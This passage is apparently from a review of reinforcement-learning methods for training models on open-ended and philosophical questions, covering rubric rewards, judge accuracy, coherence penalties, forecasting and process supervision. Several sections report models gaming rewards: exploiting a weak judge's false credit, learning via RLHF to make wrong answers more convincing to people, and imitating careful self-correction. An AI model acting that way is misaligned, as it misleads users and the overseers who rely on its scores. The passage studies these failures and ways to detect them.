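The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224, so answer D gets (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.224 ≈ 1.34. Every token in D receives this number, including those in any weak sentences.

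Standardising the rewards hides how far apart they were. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would also become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The model gets a full-sized update even if a gap of 0.01 is only noise in the judge's scores. When all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the question.

### The first results

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, stronger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Qwen wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

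They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. Compared with training on a score that the judge gave without any rubric, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

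The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so Qwen could have raised its HealthBench score by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

A second experiment used HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
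|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Contested questions have no reference answers, so the relevant comparison is between 23.9% and 32.0%, which still shows a large benefit from rubrics. But the model that wrote those rubrics could draw on established medical knowledge about what a good answer contains, and it has no comparable source for a dispute about free will. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than generic ones, such as asking for a concise and correct answer.

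Only 377 of the 20,166 medical examples were about medical ethics, and Gunjal and colleagues don't report results for them separately. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about philosophy.

Training can combine rubrics with other sources of reward. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which training on both closed questions with answer keys and open questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone. Developers could similarly mix forecasting questions or logic problems with philosophical questions.

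### When the judge is wrong

An evaluator can tolerate some errors by a judge if they average out, but a model in training can learn to cause the errors that raise its reward. Suppose the judge wrongly credits answer A, the worst answer, with answering an objection. A's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its standardised reward rises from −1.34 to 0. Answer C, the second best, did answer an objection, but its standardised reward falls from 0.45 to 0, the same as A's.

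*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected.

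| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the added credit the weak judge gave the model was undeserved. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern when trained with the weak judge on medical questions.

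Across 53,447 cases of false credit, the judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed a point the answer never stated, or accepted something that was only on roughly the right topic. All three could easily happen when judging philosophy essays. A judge might credit an essay with answering the objection from infinite welfare because the essay mentions infinity, or because a sympathetic reader could work out the reply.

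It isn't always possible to run three expensive checkers throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers, and then measure how much less probability the model assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed from the prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the checkers' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the checkers' best point. The weak judge's scores did not indicate that training should stop.

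### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reward the wrong answers if the rubric left out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the model's answers from before and after it was given medical training using the stronger judge. The checkers picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

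| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that criteria for what to include made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet shown that rebalancing the weights would fix the problem.

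These findings are limited because the final verdicts came from models, which may share blind spots, and each setting had only one training run. But training a model to write essays on moral questions would create the same incentive, because it is much easier to list the considerations a good answer should mention than the ways it can be shallow. Using the criteria in *MoReBench* for training would add another problem, since many of them reward one particular line of argument.

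Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training, but they didn't test these changes. Adding criteria for faults may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Experts who had read many of the trained model's answers might write better criteria.

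### Rubrics that change or adapt

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026) tried changing the training criteria before the model could exploit them. When they trained a model to write stories using one criterion, such as plot coherence, it kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but overall quality peaked at about step 100. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving the newest half the weight and splitting the other half equally among the older ones.

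A frozen copy of the original model judges the answers in pairs. If an answer beats five of the seven others on a criterion, its reward for that criterion is 5/7. This method depends on the model being able to recognise a better story than it usually writes. To check this, the researchers had the model write several stories and choose the best one, which was usually better than a single attempt.

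Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained Qwen3-4B to those from the original model 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each prompt. For stories, the order of the criteria mattered little, and much of the benefit came from comparing answers in pairs. Pairwise comparison alone produced a win rate of 69.6% on one test, compared with 73.9% for the full method.

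A model can't improve by judging its own arguments if it can't tell sound arguments from merely fluent ones. Before it was trained on expert ratings, the Qwen judge in the LMCA project gave high scores to many worthless critiques. If a model with that weakness judged its own critiques, training on those scores would make worthless critiques more common.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another, the judge, to apply them. Each training example was a pair of answers with the preferred one labeled. The rubric writer received a reward when its rubric led the judge to choose the preferred answer. The two models were trained in turns so that neither had to adapt to the other while both were changing.

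Training raised the pair's average accuracy on judging tests from 58.9% to 74.8%. When the pair supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's average score on instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when another trained judge supplied them. In creative writing, training with the pair led to a score of 39.3, only slightly above the 38.8 from Gunjal and colleagues' method.

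One of their examples is close to a conceptual question. A user asks whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent, and the word "war" distracts two other judges. One prefers an answer about armed conflict, and the other never reaches a decision. The judge with the learned rubric chooses correctly because the rubric requires the answer to address thumb wars. But the rubric also has criteria for multiple perspectives and a respectful tone. These may predict which answers people like, but a model could satisfy them without a good argument.

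*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) creates new criteria for every pair of answers, based on how the two differ. A judge scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. This could help with points that nobody anticipated. If only one of two essays on fish farming mentions the wild fish killed for feed, the judge can create a criterion about them. But it still has to recognise that the point matters, and it can't if neither essay mentions it. Jia and colleagues report steady gains from using the system in training, but their evidence is about general chat and writing.

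Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. For these, in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract a value from each answer without seeing the correct one, and a program then compared the two. A model judged only the remaining criteria. Failing an essential criterion reduced the reward to zero, so extra detail couldn't make up for it. On questions about images, this method beat ordinary verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points and reduced false credit. In an essay, a program could check whether quotations are genuine and probabilities are coherent, but not whether an objection is serious.

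### Learning to persuade

Using people as judges doesn't remove the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested a common form of training, in which a model learns to write answers that people are likely to approve. People then had only a few minutes to judge its answers to questions about long stories and its solutions to programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often for the stories and 18 points more often for the programs.

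The researchers discovered this only because they had the correct answers. With questions about ethics, they could have mistaken the rise in approval for progress. Experts with more time would be harder to mislead, but an expert who spends ten minutes on a critique can still miss a subtle flaw in a long argument, and training would favour the flaws that experts miss.

Persuasiveness isn't always harmful. In Khan and colleagues' debates, more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the right answer, because each debater had an opponent who could expose its mistakes. A model that learns to persuade without an opponent lacks this check. Developers could add it by rewarding a second model for finding real faults in the first model's arguments, though someone would have to judge whether the faults are real.

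### Training on coherence

A coherence reward can be computed without an expert or a rubric. In Dragonevskiy's method, a program looks for a Dutch book against the model's probabilities, and training penalises the model by the size of the guaranteed profit. If a model assigns 0.55 to "fish feel pain" and 0.60 to "fish feel pain and farming them is wrong", the penalty raises the first probability and lowers the second until they are equal.

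Training on these penalties cut the guaranteed profit from betting on claims and their negations by a factor of about 100. The improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern that wasn't in the training data. But in half the runs, the model's answers became coherent but uninformative, as they would be if it answered 0.5 to everything.

To prevent this, Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards calibration on questions with known answers. The model then became more coherent without losing accuracy on its other tasks. When he removed the trader and kept the calibration term, the profit from negations still fell by a factor of about 2.4, but the improvement between question formats disappeared, so that improvement came from the trader. The method also worked on a second model family and partly carried over to negations phrased in a new way.

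The experiments come from a single researcher, used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and didn't reduce factual errors. Coherence also doesn't determine which belief should change. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of two premises and 0.5 to a conclusion that follows from them. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 0.2, so the conclusion needs a probability of at least 0.8. The model can accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and the penalty treats both as equally good. Philosophers disagree about which to do when an argument leads to a repugnant conclusion.

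### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions eventually resolve, so their outcomes can be used to train models. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of forecasts, with reasoning, for each of a set of questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. They then trained the models to prefer the forecast in each pair that was closer to the outcome. Accuracy on new questions improved by 7% to 10%, to the level of GPT-4o. Control models trained on the same forecasts with random preferences improved less, so the additional improvement came from the outcomes rather than from practice at writing forecasts.

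The standard update needs to be changed for forecasts because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 0.8 in one attempt and 1 in another. The forecast of 0.8 gets a better Brier score on average, because the forecast of 1 does slightly better when the event happens but much worse when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size, since it turns any gap between two attempts into +1 and −1. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, for an average of +0.6, so training rewards overconfidence. Subtracting the group's average without dividing avoids this.

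*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), from an overlapping group, dropped the division from its version of this update. Its best model, also with 14 billion parameters, was trained with a related method on about 110,000 mostly synthetic questions. The average of seven of its forecasts was as accurate as OpenAI's o1 and better calibrated. Both studies compared their models with systems that are now old, and newer models may have less to gain.

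Event outcomes are a noisy training signal. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training rewards whatever reasoning led to the highest forecast, so the method needs many questions to average out the noise. Leaked information about outcomes also does more damage in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to use it. Even data without leaks trains the model only to forecast, which may or may not help it with ethical questions.

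### Turning slow answers into fast ones

A model can also learn from answers it reached by slower reasoning. *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, a 2024 paper from Meta, applied slow reasoning methods to questions without answer keys, kept the answers that stayed the same across several attempts, and trained the model to give them immediately. This training worked for a method that disregards a user's irrelevant opinion and for one that evaluates answers in parts and combines the results. It failed for chains of thought on school mathematics, where the model apparently still needed to write the steps.

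This transfers judgements the model can already reach. To go further, developers would have to repeat the cycle, using the improved fast model in the next round of slow reasoning. Each round helps only if slow answers are better than fast ones, and the evidence for that is mixed when models judge arguments. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings improved after reasoning, but thinking mode made no difference on average for the 2025 models.

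Agreement between attempts is also a poor filter for hard arguments. If most of the slow attempts share a mistake, training teaches the model to make it faster, without writing out the reasoning where a reader might have spotted it.

### Rewarding the process or the result

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores the steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check every step of 1,000 mathematics solutions from a small Qwen model. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were right. A single reward for the whole solution would have encouraged those wrong steps and discouraged those right ones.

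Their method assigns each criterion to the step it concerns, so it rewards or penalizes only the tokens in that step. It compares the step with the same step in other attempts, and keeps a separate reward for a correct final answer. Compared with Gunjal and colleagues' method, average accuracy was 3.57 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model. On a set of competition problems, the share of solutions with both a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

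This would be valuable in philosophy too, because a reward for the reasoning steps could favour the Aunt Dahlia critique that identifies the faulty premise, which a reward for the verdict could not do.

But rewarding steps can also teach a model to imitate careful thinking. When Xie and colleagues used a single overall rubric score that included credit for rechecking work, 48.1% of attempts on the competition problems got stuck in repeated self-correction. Their own method reduced this to 26.5%, but it relied on an answer key. They derived the rubrics by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the reward for the final answer limited how much a model could gain from looking careful. Developers could not build such rubrics or reward final answers this way on a contested question, because it has no answer key.

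*Against RL*, a post by Elicit, which builds AI research tools, makes a broader case against reinforcement learning, calling it "System 1 learning". A model may deliberate at length before it answers, but the update that follows is a fixed, simple reaction to a score. The post contrasts this with how a company's staff learn from a new product feature that fails. They ask whether users didn't want the feature or whether it was slow, and they use earlier tests to rule out some explanations. They learn a lot from one case, including which conclusions not to draw. Reinforcement learning would need many failed launches to learn the same lesson.

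Elicit adds that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to read and encourages reward hacking. As evidence on readability, it cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its chains of thought. DeepSeek reduced that problem in R1 by first training it on readable examples and rewarding consistent language. The claim about reward hacking is better supported, since Mahmoud and colleagues found reward hacking even with a strong judge and detailed rubrics.

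Elicit's alternative, "System 2 learning", would have the system reflect on what each piece of evidence justifies before changing its beliefs. Elicit admits that this will need a major rethink and offers no method to test. Reflection also doesn't supply correct answers to check against, so a system that misreads an argument could also draw the wrong lesson from its failure. Elicit's strongest point may be about transparency, since people could inspect a written lesson and reject it, but they can't interpret a change to billions of weights.

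### From better judges to better arguments

A model trained on expert ratings could provide the reward for training another model to write new arguments. The Qwen judge from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is a candidate, but its accuracy on existing critiques isn't evidence that a model trained with it as the reward would write better ones.

The rubric experiments don't provide that evidence either. They cover medicine, science, instruction following, general chat, fiction, mathematics, code and questions about images. Fiction comes closest, because it has no answer key and people still preferred the trained model's work. But readers' preferences are weaker evidence of quality for arguments than for stories, because pleasing readers is most of what a fiction writer wants, whereas an argument that readers prefer may still be wrong.
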